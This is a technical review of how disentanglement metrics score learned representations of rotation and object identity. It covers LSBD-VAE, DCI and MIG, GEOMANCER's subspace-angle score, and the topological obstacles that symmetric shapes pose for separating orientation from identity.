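With labels, LSBD-VAE has by far the lowest $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$ on both datasets. Without labels, it does worse than the plain VAE on both, so the improvement comes from the known turns and not from the circular latent space. (For the unlabelled run on the airplanes, training failed with the usual network and the researchers used a different one.)

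MIG barely reflects the improvement. On COIL-100 it rises from 0.011 to 0.013, an increase of less than one standard deviation. This is expected, since the same kind of code got a MIG of 0 in the hand calculation.

The Modularity scores are more puzzling, because the metric should not penalize a circular encoding. Modularity rises from 0.415 to 0.947 on the airplanes but falls from 0.986 to 0.802 on COIL-100. Tonnaer and colleagues write that LSBD-VAE matches or outperforms the traditional models on Modularity and the FactorVAE score, but on COIL-100 it falls short on both.

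The VAE's Modularity score of 0.986 doesn't show that it encoded both identity and orientation, because Modularity doesn't measure whether every factor has a coordinate. The COIL-100 objects differ so much in colour and shape that all seven of the VAE's coordinates could mainly encode identity and the score would still be close to 1. Similarly, the Quessard model scored 0.999 on Modularity on Arrow, but in the run that Tonnaer and colleagues illustrate, it had learned the arrow's rotation but not its colour.

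The drop to 0.802 may come from how the angles are numbered. If the five identity coordinates of LSBD-VAE kept the VAE's average of 0.986, the two circle coordinates would average only 0.34. Each batch contains a single object, so the training loss doesn't require the zero angles of the cat and the wooden block to be at the same place on the circle. If the zeros are scattered, a cosine of 0.8 indicates the angle only when the object is already known. Pooled over all 100 objects, the circle coordinates would then carry little information about either factor, so the Modularity formula would compare two small numbers.

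Airplanes all have a nose and a tail, so an encoder could plausibly give them all the same zero angle, which would explain the 0.947. The published scores are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$ would not detect zero angles that differ between objects, because the evaluator computes it for one object at a time.

### Near-zero spread with a DCI of 0.4

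On the datasets with two circular factors, the contrast between the metrics is sharper.

| Dataset | Model | $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$ | DCI | MIG | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | VAE | 0.634 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.579 |
| Square | LSBD-VAE, all labels | 0.000 | 0.380 | 0.027 | 0.999 |
| Arrow | VAE | 1.316 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.961 |
| Arrow | LSBD-VAE, all labels | 0.000 | 0.444 | 0.027 | 0.999 |
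| Airplane | VAE | 1.342 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.801 |
| Airplane | LSBD-VAE, all labels | 0.132 | 0.161 | 0.021 | 0.913 |

LSBD-VAE doesn't need all of these labels. On Square, 512 labelled pairs of pictures were enough to bring $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$ to 0.000, with three quarters of the pictures unlabelled. Arrow needed 768 pairs, and on Airplane 256 pairs gave 0.153. Tonnaer and colleagues also simulated an agent that repeatedly applies a small known turn or shift and observes the result. Training on 50 such paths of 100 pictures each gave 0.005 on Square, 0.016 on Arrow and 0.185 on Airplane.

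No model scores above 0.030 on MIG or above 0.024 on SAP on any of the five datasets. Tonnaer and colleagues attribute these low scores to each cyclic factor needing two dimensions, the same explanation that Painter and colleagues gave for their results on Flatland.

That explanation doesn't work for DCI disentanglement, yet a code with no measurable spread on Square still scores only about 0.4. With two factors, that score means roughly 15% of a typical coordinate's importance belongs to the wrong factor. Tonnaer and colleagues attribute the low score to the predictor, a set of boosted decision trees. They argue that the trees predict cyclic factors poorly and therefore assign importance to too many coordinates.

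The number of positions seems to matter more than whether they are cyclic. Flatland's positions are cyclic too, but there are only about seven in each direction, and ForwardVAE's DCI there was 0.960. On Square, the trees have to separate 64 positions, with fewer examples of each. Isolating one position takes a narrow range of both the cosine and the sine. In a perfect code, the vertical coordinates are useless for predicting horizontal position, so any importance they receive comes from trees fitting chance patterns in the training sample. More classes and fewer examples per class make this more likely. Scoring one fixed code at seven positions and then at 64 would test this explanation.

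DCI still ranks the models correctly on Square, with 0.380 for LSBD-VAE and 0.009 for the VAE, but the absolute scores are misleading.

### From one object to another

Tonnaer and colleagues also say that ordinary disentanglement models have no clear direction for either identity or orientation, and they illustrate this by morphing one COIL-100 object into another.

The LSBD-VAE paper averages the five identity coordinates over all views of each of two objects and draws a straight line between the two averages. It then combines points on this line with evenly spaced points on the circle and decodes each combination into a picture. In the resulting grid, the object changes along one axis and its orientation along the other.

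CC-VAE has no separate coordinates to average in this way, so they draw a line from the code of one picture to the code of another. Between the wooden object and the orange cat, CC-VAE produces a green object, because the line passes through codes that belong to something else. LSBD-VAE changes one object into the other without producing a third in between.

The comparison relies on three pairs of objects and on judging pictures by eye. It also favors LSBD-VAE, which was trained with labels that identified the circle. CC-VAE's views of an object may still form a loop, but the loop's shape can differ between objects, and the user would need a set of known views to trace it. This difference matters to someone who wants to turn the cat by 40 degrees, but MIG doesn't reflect it, since CC-VAE and LSBD-VAE both score 0.013 on COIL-100.

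Generating new objects worked less well. When the researchers sampled random identity codes and varied the orientation around the circle, each row of pictures looked fairly consistent from view to view, but the objects had no clear shape.

### What a low score leaves out

Identity has no separate score. On COIL-100, a low $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$ shows that the views of each object lie close to an evenly traversed circle, but not that different objects have different codes or that the five identity coordinates stay constant as an object turns.

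The score also does not require a turn to act the same way for every object. An encoder could send the cat clockwise and the wooden block anticlockwise around the same circle. Each object would score 0 with its own $\omega$, even though no single matrix for a 30-degree turn would work for both. On Airplane, by contrast, the evaluator pools all the colours before measuring the spread, so a turn must act the same way for every colour.

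Reporting a second number would help. *Equivariance by Contrast* (2025) gives a classifier's accuracy on image content and, separately, a score for the part of the code that represents transformations.

The PCA step would also discard a third coordinate that jumped about erratically as the object turned, if it varied less than the other two, because it would then lie mostly outside the plane. Tonnaer and colleagues' practical score could then be lower than the true value, although they call it an upper bound.

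The frequency search allows a score of 0 even with $\omega = 2$, where opposite views of an object share a code. That is correct for an object that looks the same from both sides, but for a mug the code loses half the information about orientation, and the score does not show it.

An encoder that ignores orientation produces a code with no spread, which the formal definition counts as perfect. Small random variations in the code change this result, because rescaling enlarges them to full size. On Square, CC-VAE scored 0.000 on the FactorVAE metric and close to chance on the BetaVAE metric, so it had apparently stopped encoding position. Its $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$ was 1.905, near the worst possible.

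The comparison between models isn't neutral either, because LSBD-VAE trains on a loss derived from the metric and is given the correct turns, while the ordinary VAEs are given only pictures. On COIL-100, it had labels for every picture later used to score it. Tonnaer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully fair and say they mainly want to examine the properties of the representations. The 0.112 therefore shows that the model can reach its training objective on these photographs, but is little evidence of how it would do on objects it wasn't trained on.

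The evaluator needs the exact rotation for every picture and a dataset containing every combination of the circular factors. The published code handles only rotations in a plane. Other symmetry groups would need their own methods for finding subspaces and describing how the group acts on them.

### Searching a museum collection

Tonnaer and colleagues entered LSBD-VAE in a public contest that tested the half of the code their metric doesn't score. *SHREC 2021*, by Sipiran, Lazo and colleagues, describes the contest, which was on retrieving cultural heritage objects. According to Tonnaer's thesis, the contest used 3D scans of 938 archaeological objects from a museum in Peru. One task was to find objects in the same shape category as a query object, out of eight categories chosen by archaeologists.

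The team rendered each scan from several angles and trained five kinds of network on the images. All five used a triplet loss, which pulls objects of the same category together in the code and pushes other objects away. The simplest network was only an encoder. LSBD-VAE encoded orientation on a circle and described shape using only its remaining coordinates, averaged over the views.

LSBD-VAE beat a fair number of other entries but was not competitive with the best and did worse than the team's own plain encoder. A diffusion VAE that placed the shape code on a sphere, with no separate part for orientation, came first on two of the five measures. Tonnaer thinks LSBD-VAE was too restricted and didn't separate orientation from shape well enough. He adds that some of the objects look nearly the same from different angles.

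Another, simpler reason may be that all the networks averaged their codes over the views of an object. This averaging already removes most of the effect of orientation, so a separate circle for orientation adds little. The circle might help retrieval more if the query were a single photograph from an unknown angle.

Tonnaer also tested models on combinations of factors missing from training, and reports that LSBD-VAE and the traditional models all generalised poorly to them. These tests used toy datasets, left out large blocks of combinations, and relied mostly on the probabilities the models assigned to the new pictures. He notes that LSBD-VAE's encoder may remain reasonably equivariant even where those probabilities are low.

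### The model and the metric in 2026

Dang-Nhu, Annabi and Argentieri (2026), in *Disentangled Representation Learning Through Unsupervised Symmetry Group Discovery*, use LSBD-VAE as their supervised baseline. This is not the Dang-Nhu who scored slots and objects in 2021. Their model, GMA-VAE, learns the action matrices that LSBD-VAE must be given. They measure disentanglement with the Independence Score and the traditional metrics, not with $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$.

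One of their environments places two or three COIL objects side by side. The agent can rotate each object or rearrange them, so the factors are several circular orientations and a discrete order. They also use 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes that Tonnaer and colleagues had avoided because they saw no clear group structure in it. Dang-Nhu and colleagues impose one by treating every factor, including size and shape, as a loop, so the smallest size follows the largest.

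Across the five discrete environments, LSBD-VAE scored 0.96 to 0.99 on Independence and 0.95 to 0.99 on DCI, but only 0.01 to 0.10 on MIG. DCI was 0.99 on 3DShapes, where no factor has more than 15 values. On pictures of a robot arm with 40 angles around each of two axes, GMA-VAE's DCI was only 0.53, although its Independence Score was 0.97. These figures support the idea that DCI falls as the number of angles grows, though the models and pictures also differ.

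The environment with two COIL objects shows how much MIG depends on dimension. Swapping the two objects twice restores their original order, so a single coordinate that changes sign can represent the swap linearly. GMA-VAE can use this one-dimensional form and had a MIG of 0.46, while LSBD-VAE had a MIG of 0.01. Both models scored at least 0.99 on Independence.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues also find practical benefits that the thesis did not. They trained models on transitions in which only the rightmost object turned, then tested them on turns of the other objects. With two objects, LSBD-VAE's prediction error was 0.000076 on both familiar and new transitions, while an entangled model's error rose from 0.000067 to 0.05. This test is easier than Tonnaer's because they withheld certain actions, whereas he withheld whole combinations of factor values. LSBD-VAE's exact matrices also allowed it to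 stay accurate over sequences of up to 10,000 actions.

*Equivariant Latent Alignment via Flow Matching under Group Symmetries* (2026) replaces the spread with an angle error. For rotations in a plane, the error is the angle of the rotation that best aligns the predicted code with the code of the actual rotated picture. An angle is easier to interpret than a $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$ of 0.112, and the same idea extends to rotations in three dimensions. The paper also compares the decoded picture with the real one, which partly checks identity, because a picture of the wrong object at the right angle would have a large error.

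## Free 3D rotation and moving light, scored by angles between subspaces

An object on a turntable turns about one axis, so a circle describes its orientation. An object that can turn about any axis has three degrees of freedom, and the order of its turns matters. If you give a book a quarter turn about a vertical axis and then one about a horizontal axis, it ends up in a different orientation than if you make the same turns in the opposite order. No three continuous coordinates can give every orientation its own set of values.

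In *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020), Pfau, Higgins and colleagues made a dataset with free 3D rotation because existing datasets covered only azimuth and a limited range of elevations. They rendered two 3D scans, the Stanford Bunny and the Stanford Dragon, 100,000 times each. Every picture shows the object at a random orientation, lit from a random point on a surrounding sphere. The true state of each picture is given by 12 numbers, nine for the object's 3×3 rotation matrix and three for the light's unit vector.

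Pfau and colleagues do not use the existing disentanglement scores because most are based on a causal or probabilistic idea of disentanglement, whereas they use the symmetry-based definition. Many of the scores also assume that each factor is one-dimensional.

### The angle between two subspaces

Turning the Bunny slightly can change the picture's state in three independent directions, and shifting the light slightly can change it in two. The directions for each factor span its tangent subspace. These subspaces differ from picture to picture, just as a board lying flat on the ground in Paris is not parallel to one in Quito. The method under test therefore has to output a set of subspaces for every picture, which the evaluator compares with the true ones.

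The comparison uses principal angles, and *Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)* (2022) gives the standard method for computing them. The method represents each subspace as a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, then multiplies the transpose of one matrix by the other. The singular values of the product are the cosines of the angles. Rotating the whole space doesn't change the angles.

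For picture $i$, let $\theta_{i,jk}$ be the largest principal angle between true subspace $j$ and recovered subspace $k$, or $\pi/2$ if their dimensions differ. With $t$ pictures and $m$ factors, the score is

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\min_{\sigma}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\theta_{i,j\sigma(j)},$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all ways of pairing the true subspaces with the recovered ones. The result is in radians, so 0 is perfect and 1.57 is the worst possible.

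Pfau and colleagues give the chance level as 1.26 ± 0.23, which matches the largest angle between a fixed plane and a random plane in five dimensions. The cosine $c$ of that angle has density $2 - 6c^2 + 4c^3$, so the angle has a mean of 1.26 and a standard deviation of 0.23. The chance level is therefore the score for guessing directions at random with the correct dimensions, and a method that also gets the dimensions wrong can score worse.

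The score uses only the largest angle, so it gives no partial credit. A recovered plane that contains one of the light's two directions exactly, but replaces the other with a turn of the object, gets 90 degrees. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) compares subspaces with a gentler measure, the root mean square of all the principal angles, which would be 64 degrees here. That measure can also compare subspaces of different dimensions, but it is 0 for a plane inside a larger subspace, so it would not penalise a method for adding extra directions to a factor.

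When the code being scored is not the true state, the recovered subspaces lie in a different space from the true ones. For each picture, Pfau and colleagues therefore use its neighbours to find the rotation or reflection that best matches the two spaces locally, and then measure the angles between the subspaces. This requires the evaluator to have the true state of every picture.

### Arrows carried around loops

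Pfau and colleagues used this score to test GEOMANCER (Geometric Manifold Component Estimator). The algorithm takes a set of points, such as true states or another model's codes, and estimates the tangent subspace of each factor at each point without using labels or training an encoder.

The idea comes from moving arrows over curved surfaces. Suppose an arrow lies flat on a globe at the North Pole, pointing down the Greenwich meridian. It slides without twisting down to the equator, east a quarter of the way around the equator, and back up to the pole. It now points 90 degrees from its original direction. This sliding without twisting is called parallel transport, and the rotation that a loop produces is the loop's holonomy.

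Suppose the data have two factors, each a position on its own globe. A loop through the combined space can turn an arrow that lies on the first globe, but it can't tilt the arrow towards the second. Each globe's tangent plane is therefore a subspace that every loop leaves unchanged. The de Rham decomposition theorem (1952) is the converse. If every loop leaves some subspace unchanged, the manifold is locally a product, with one factor along that subspace and the other at right angles to it. The whole manifold is a product if it also has no missing points or edges and every loop on it can shrink to a point.

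Nobody can check every loop, so GEOMANCER checks single steps between neighbouring points:

1. Connect each point to its nearest neighbours and apply PCA to the differences between them. This gives the tangent space at that point, which has five dimensions for the Bunny. The user has to supply that number.
2. For each pair of neighbours $i$ and $j$, find the orthonormal matrix $Q_{ij}$ that best approximates the projection of one tangent space onto the other. This matrix carries arrows across one step.
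3. Look for ways to place a symmetric matrix $\Sigma_i$ at every point so that neighbouring matrices agree after transport. In other words, make this sum as close to zero as possible everywhere:
$$\sum_{j}\left(\Sigma_i - Q_{ij}^{T}\,\Sigma_j\,Q_{ij}\right).$$
4. Find the directions that the resulting matrices share and group them into subspaces.

If every step preserves a field of matrices, so does every loop, since a loop is a chain of steps. The projection onto the light's tangent plane is one such field. GEOMANCER excludes multiples of the identity matrix, which contain no information about directions, leaving $m - 1$ independent fields for $m$ factors. A gap in the eigenvalues from step 3 therefore shows how many factors there are.

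On artificial products of spheres and rotation groups, GEOMANCER separated up to five factors. Each product required a minimum amount of data, above which the error fell quickly, though the published error curves omit points where the algorithm got the dimensions wrong. The largest runs, with a million points on a product of five spheres, had not finished when Pfau and colleagues stopped them after five days. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the manifold's dimension.

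### The Bunny and the Dragon

| Input to GEOMANCER | Bunny | Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| True state, randomly rotated | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| True state, each coordinate rescaled | 0.72 ± 0.68 | 0.96 ± 0.70 |
| True state after a random linear map | 1.42 ± 0.09 | 1.26 ± 0.37 |
| Laplacian eigenmaps, 15 coordinates | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Pixels | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| β-VAE code | 1.30 ± 0.02 | 1.15 ± 0.09 |
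| Chance | 1.26 ± 0.23 | 1.26 ± 0.23 |

GEOMANCER's error is about 1.4 degrees when it works from the true state. Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that arranges points so that neighbours stay close together, gives errors of 21 and 18 degrees. For this method, Pfau and colleagues supplied information about which pictures were neighbours in the true state. They conclude that correct information about distances is enough for GEOMANCER to work.

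They also conclude that it is necessary, because distorting the true state ruins the result. The random linear map loses no information, and the mapped state still satisfies LSBD, which allows oblique subspaces. But shifting the light and turning the object no longer move the state in perpendicular directions, so the manifold is no longer a product in the sense de Rham's theorem requires.

GEOMANCER probably fails after rescaling because stretching leaves some regions sparsely sampled or sharply curved, and the algorithm estimates each tangent space from only about ten neighbours. The theorem doesn't explain these failures. Stretching each coordinate separately turns the light's sphere into an ellipsoid and deforms the set of rotations, but the two remain at right angles and distances still combine as they do in a product, so GEOMANCER should still be able to separate them with unlimited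 data. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten runs, they are close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1.57, so most runs must have either nearly succeeded or failed completely.

Pixel distances have a more basic problem, which Gupta and colleagues describe using a coloured object that varies in hue and size. Changing the hue affects every pixel of the object, so the resulting pixel distance grows in proportion to the object's width $s$. Changing the size affects only the edge, so the distance grows with $\sqrt{s}$. Hue and size are statistically independent, but no fixed rescaling makes their pixel distances combine as they would in a product space. If the two effects are perpendicular, these rates describe a curved surface, where carrying the hue direction around a loop turns it towards the size direction. GEOMANCER would therefore treat hue and size as one factor,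 even if it measured pixel distances perfectly. Light and orientation probably interact in a similar way, since turning the Bunny changes few pixels on its unlit side.

The β-VAE codes did not solve the problem either. Pfau and colleagues trained 130 models for each object and ranked them by how closely each agreed with models that had the same settings but different random seeds. The top-ranked models used only two or four coordinates, too few for five degrees of freedom, and every coordinate changed both the pose and the lighting.

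A NeurIPS reviewer of *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) asked how the method could be practical if it already struggled with simple, densely sampled renderings. In their published reply, Pfau and colleagues call GEOMANCER "halfway to a complete solution" and leave learning the right distances to later work. That description fits the table, where every successful result uses information from the true state.

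### Flat circles and separate objects

GEOMANCER can't separate two circular factors, even with perfect distances. A circle is flat, though it looks curved on paper, in the sense that an arrow lying along it points the same way after travelling all the way round. The product of two circles is flat too. On Flatland's wrap-around grid, carrying an arrow around any loop leaves its direction unchanged, whether it starts out horizontal, vertical or at any angle in between, so nothing singles out horizontal and vertical as the two factors.

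*On the de Rham-Wu decomposition for Riemannian and Lorentzian manifolds* (2016) includes this case in its statement of the theorem, in which a manifold splits into one flat factor and several curved ones that can't be divided further. *Similarity structures and de Rham decomposition* (2015) specifies that the split into smaller subspaces is unique only outside the flat part. For Flatland, step 3 of the algorithm would find two independent fields instead of one, which implies three factors in a two-dimensional space. The two fields also have no directions in common, so step 4 would fail.

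A single circular factor is easier to handle. If an object turned on a turntable while the light moved over a sphere, the circle would be the entire flat part and the sphere the curved part, so the theorem would separate them.

The theory does not cover discrete factors such as object identity. There are no small steps between the Bunny and the Dragon, so identity has no tangent space, no tangent vectors to transport and no angles to measure. Pfau and colleagues ran GEOMANCER on each object separately, so identity was not a factor in their experiment.

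The score has fewer restrictions than the algorithm. It can compare any two sets of subspaces, including the lines along which a Flatland code changes with horizontal and vertical position. It wouldn't penalise the cosine–sine code for an angle for using a second coordinate. Because tangent directions are local, it also wouldn't penalise the cut angle, whose jump affects only one point on the circle. It can't score identity for any method.

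### Other ways to recover the factors

*Product Manifold Learning* (Zhang, Moscovich and Singer, 2020) separates flat factors using waves instead of arrows. Every manifold has natural standing waves, like the tones of a drum. On a product, each wave is either a wave of one factor or the product of a wave from each, in which case its eigenvalue is the sum of theirs. The algorithm finds waves that are close to the product of two others, assigns those two to different factors, and uses these assignments to sort the waves into two groups. This works on flat spaces because the waves depend on the overall size and shape of the space, which loops on a flat surface don't reveal.

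Zhang and colleagues recovered the two sides of a rectangle and the two circles of a torus. They also tested their algorithm on 10,000 simulated microscope images of a protein in which one part rotated through 360 degrees and another stretched. The algorithm separated the rotation from the stretch, and plotting two of the rotation's waves against each other gave a circle.

Like GEOMANCER, the method needs accurate distances, and the experiments cover only two factors. It might also fail to separate factors of equal size. The rectangle had sides of 2.77 and 1.5, but on a grid with as many columns as rows, such as Flatland's, matching horizontal and vertical waves have the same eigenvalue, so the computation could return any mixture of the two.

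*Learning disentangled representations via product manifold projection* (Fumero, Cosmo and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for known distances by training on pairs of pictures that share at least one factor. The model divides the code into subspaces of any dimension, and the paper adapts MIG to them in two ways. MIG-PCA reduces each subspace to its main axis, which would keep only one coordinate of a circle. MIG-KM clusters the points in each subspace with k-means and treats the cluster number as a single discrete variable. With at least as many clusters as the factor has values, MIG-KM could give a nearly perfect score to both a circle and a one-hot identity.

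They tested this on 3D scans of ten people in ten poses, with identity and pose as the factors. As the code grew from 4 to 16 coordinates, the reconstruction error fell by more than a third. The ordinary MIG fell from 4.4% to 2.7%, while MIG-KM fell only from 10.6% to 9.5%. MIG-KM is less sensitive to the number of coordinates, though 10% is a low score. Unlike the angle score, it can include identity, but like MIG, it does not check whether orientation forms a loop.

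Later work has also tried to supply the missing distances. *Disentangled Representation Learning with the Gromov-Monge Gap* (2024) trains encoders to preserve distances or angles between data points as far as possible, and reports better disentanglement on four standard benchmarks. Preserving distances would not be enough if the distances in the data are misleading, as in the example of hue and size.

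Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, combines the curvature implied by a pretrained encoder's distances with how the density of the data changes around each point. The method finds individual directions along which the data vary independently, so it doesn't assign a subspace to a factor with several dimensions. Using density could help with flat factors, but not when the data cover them evenly. On an evenly sampled product of two circles, the curvature and the changes in density are both zero, so every direction is again equally good.

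*Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* (2026) uses holonomy to compare trained networks rather than to separate factors. It measures how a network's features turn as its input goes around a small loop. In one test, a network that responded consistently to shifted images had a holonomy about a thousand times smaller than one that did not.

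## Symmetric shapes, for which orientation has no subspace of its own

A plain white ball looks the same in every orientation, unlike the Stanford Bunny. If a ball replaces one of the 100 objects in the hand calculation, each photographed at 64 orientations, the collection has 99 × 64 + 1 = 6,337 distinct pictures instead of 6,400. A plain square box would have only 16 distinct views, because it looks the same after every quarter turn. The set of distinguishable orientations therefore depends on the object, so identity and orientation do not form a product.

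Metrics that allow a factor to occupy a whole subspace usually still assume a product structure. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) examine the case without that structure in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*.

### A blank picture has only one position

Their simplest example is a picture of three pixels in a row. A shift moves each pixel one place to the right, and the last pixel wraps round to the first place. A picture's *orbit* is the set of pictures that shifts can produce from it. The orbit of (1, 0, 0) has three pictures, but the orbit of the blank picture (0, 0, 0) has only one.

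In their definition, a disentangled code has two parts. The position part contains only information about the shift, and all of it, while the identity part contains the rest and doesn't change when the picture shifts. Every orbit must then occupy the same three points in the position part, because otherwise that part would contain information about which picture it is. The blank picture has only one code, so it cannot occupy three points.

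Leaving out the uniform pictures does not solve the problem. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the pictures $(1-t, t, 0)$ change gradually from $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 1, 0)$, and none of them is uniform. The position part has to start at one of the three points and end at another, and since there are no points in between, it must jump somewhere along the way.

Bouchacourt and colleagues turn this into a theorem: no continuous encoder can disentangle a finite group of transformations into subspaces if the group acts on all of $\mathbb{R}^N$, the space of all pictures with $N$ pixels. They assume that the encoder loses no information and that all orbits occupy the same points in the part of the code for the transformation. The proof has three steps:

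1. Take a picture with no symmetry. If the group has ten rotations, its orbit has ten pictures, and the orientation part must give them ten different values.
2. Every other picture must get one of the same ten values.
3. Any picture can change smoothly into any other, so a continuous orientation part can take only one value in total, which contradicts step 1.

### A triangle with a mark on one corner

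In the triangle example, the jumps occur when a faint mark breaks the symmetry. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees. If one corner has a faint mark, the same turn moves the mark to another corner, so the pictures before and after the turn differ. If the code puts orientation on a circle of radius 1, the codes for these two pictures must be 120 degrees apart, a distance of 1.73.

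As the mark fades, both pictures approach the plain triangle, so a continuous encoder must bring their codes together, but the codes have to stay 1.73 apart. A steep enough continuous encoder could keep them that far apart for any one mark, but no continuous encoder can do so for every mark, however faint. The same problem arises near every picture with a symmetry.

Bouchacourt and colleagues also argue that the identity part cannot be differentiable at symmetric pictures without losing information, but that does not follow. For three pixels $a$, $b$ and $c$, the quantities

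$$a+b+c,\quad ab+bc+ca,\quad abc,\quad (a-b)(b-c)(c-a)$$

are smooth, do not change under shifts, and together identify the orbit. The argument in the paper compares only first-order changes, and these four quantities can still differ at second order. The obstacle is therefore in the orientation part.

### Planes that turn at different speeds

The requirement that all orbits occupy the same points is stricter than LSBD, which only requires transformations to act linearly on separate subspaces. The three-pixel picture shows the difference. A shift rotates the three-dimensional space of pictures by 120 degrees about the line of uniform pictures. This leaves average brightness, the position along that line, unchanged and rotates the plane perpendicular to the line.

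With these axes, the pixel values are already a continuous code that loses no information and satisfies LSBD. Uniform pictures lie at the centre of the plane, where rotation has no effect, and faint patterns lie nearby. But distance from the centre depends on contrast, so the plane contains information about identity as well as position.

The triangle needs more than one plane. In a plane where the code rotates once per turn of the object, the unmarked triangle must lie at the centre, so this plane can't record its orientation. A second plane, where the code rotates three times per turn, can. As the mark fades, the code moves smoothly to the centre of the first plane and stays in the same position in the second. The planes that contain the orientation therefore depend on the shape, so orientation has no subspace of its own.

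Tonnaer discusses this work in his thesis and keeps the separate subspaces, handling topology by choosing a suitable latent space, such as a circle. A circle solves the problem of the cut angle but not the problem of the triangle, because a circle of fixed radius leaves out the centre, the only point a rotation doesn't move.

### Rotated digits and random shapes

Bouchacourt and colleagues first looked for the problem in models trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They rotated each image to ten evenly spaced angles. When they trained a VAE, a β-VAE and a CCI-VAE on the digit 4 alone, each model had a coordinate that rotated the digit through a range of orientations. They chose the coordinate by eye, and by the earlier argument about circles and lines, it can't have covered a full turn continuously. When they trained the same models on all ten digits, no coordinate changed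 the orientation without also changing the shape.

They then encoded each test digit at all ten angles and measured how much each coordinate varied. The variation was spread over many coordinates. To check whether it lay in a small subspace at an angle to the axes, they applied PCA to the ten codes of each digit and averaged the results over digits. They found no such subspace, even though the test allowed a different one for each digit.

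Given the reasoning about planes, using several directions for rotation isn't necessarily a fault. The stronger evidence against these models is that changing a coordinate altered both orientation and shape.

A second experiment added supervision, which worked for some digits and failed for others. An autoencoder received a picture and a known angle, and had to produce the picture rotated by that angle. Between the encoder and decoder, a fixed matrix rotated the first two latent coordinates by the angle and left the rest unchanged.

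The researchers then made 2,000 shapes, each from five random points joined by straight lines, rotated them to ten angles, and kept half of the data for testing. On many shapes, the model drew a different, stereotyped shape instead of rotating the one it was given. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model with more training might do better.

The theorem alone does not explain this failure, because a perfect code for these 2,000 shapes exists. Five random points almost never form an exactly symmetric shape, and a continuous function can take any values on a finite set of pictures. But a model that has to rotate new shapes must work for the whole family they come from. Any five points can move smoothly to any other five, and the family includes the regular pentagon, which looks the same after two of the 36-degree steps. Training on more shapes would bring the model closer to the impossible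 case.

### Operators that act on the whole code

Bouchacourt and colleagues propose giving up separate subspaces. In their definition, each kind of transformation has its own operator, which may change every coordinate of the code. A code is disentangled if the encoder is equivariant under these operators.

For ten rotations, the *shift operator* divides the code into blocks of ten coordinates and moves the entries of each block along one place per 36-degree step, with the last wrapping round to the first. In a different basis, the operator rotates a set of planes at different speeds and leaves some directions unchanged. The code for a symmetric shape is zero in some of these planes, so the encoder can be continuous.

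They tested this with a linear encoder and compared it with the operator that rotates only two coordinates. The table gives the mean squared error on test pictures. For the last column, the model had to infer the transformation by comparing the two pictures' codes.

| Data | Two coordinates | Shift operator | Shift operator, transformation inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 10 rotations | 0.0208 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
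| Shapes, 10 horizontal positions | 0.0352 | 0.0052 | 0.0097 |
| Digits, 10 rotations | 0.0660 | 0.0004 | 0.0035 |
| Digits, 10 horizontal positions | 0.0838 | 0.0079 | not tested |

On rotated shapes, the shift operator's error is about a hundred times smaller than the two-coordinate operator's. With a linear encoder, however, the two-coordinate operator was bound to fail for a reason unrelated to continuity. Under the paper's assumption that every pixel moves, a rotation leaves a tenth of the dimensions of picture space unchanged, and an invertible linear encoder preserves that proportion. The shift operator correctly leaves 80 of 800 dimensions unchanged, but the two-coordinate operator leaves 798 unchanged.

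The approach also handles transformations whose order matters. It applies one operator after another, with a learned linear layer between them, and had an error of 0.0049 on shapes when combining four rotations with 25 positions. Higgins and colleagues' definition excludes this case because it requires different kinds of transformation to commute. Tonnaer considers distributed operators an interesting way forward for such groups of transformations.

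The shift operator covers only transformations that act linearly on pixels and return to the start after a known number of steps. As an object turns on a turntable, some of its surface goes out of view, so its rotation isn't a linear operation on the image.

A more basic objection is that equivariance over the whole code is easy to satisfy. Raw pixels satisfy it, with image rotation as the operator, but are not considered disentangled. Under this definition, a user can rotate an object by operating on its code, but the object's orientation or identity may still be hard to read from that code.

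An early version of the LSBD metric, where lower is better, has a related weakness. Bouchacourt and colleagues report scores of 0.0020 for the shift operator and 0.0106 for the two-coordinate operator. Both look nearly perfect, although the second model visibly failed to turn the shapes. Its score may be low only because its code mostly ignores orientation. The failure is apparent from the reconstruction error instead.

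### Collections without symmetric objects

The theorem covers every possible picture, including blank ones and every blend of two objects, but real datasets are much smaller. *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition* (Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues, 2022) proves that if every nontrivial rotation changes every picture, the data split exactly into an object class and a pose. The only differences that matter between equivariant codes of this form are how they label the objects and where they set each object's zero angle.

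Their result does not cover continuity, but this is not a problem when there are a limited number of distinct objects. The views of a mug and the views of a shoe form two separate loops, and an encoder can map both to the same circle without handling any objects in between. LSBD-VAE's success on turntable pictures is consistent with this.

For objects that can change gradually into one another, removing the symmetric ones may not be enough. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, study rules that turn every set of points to a standard orientation. Take two labelled dots that rotate together about a fixed centre. Unless both dots are at the centre, only a full turn restores them. A natural rule turns the pair until the first dot lies on the horizontal axis, but it fails when that dot passes through the centre.

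Dym and colleagues prove that every such rule is discontinuous somewhere. This is because rotating the pair through a full turn traces a loop in the space of all pairs, and this loop can shrink to a point without passing through the one symmetric case. A continuous rule would have to map this loop to one that goes once around the circle of orientations, which cannot shrink to a point.

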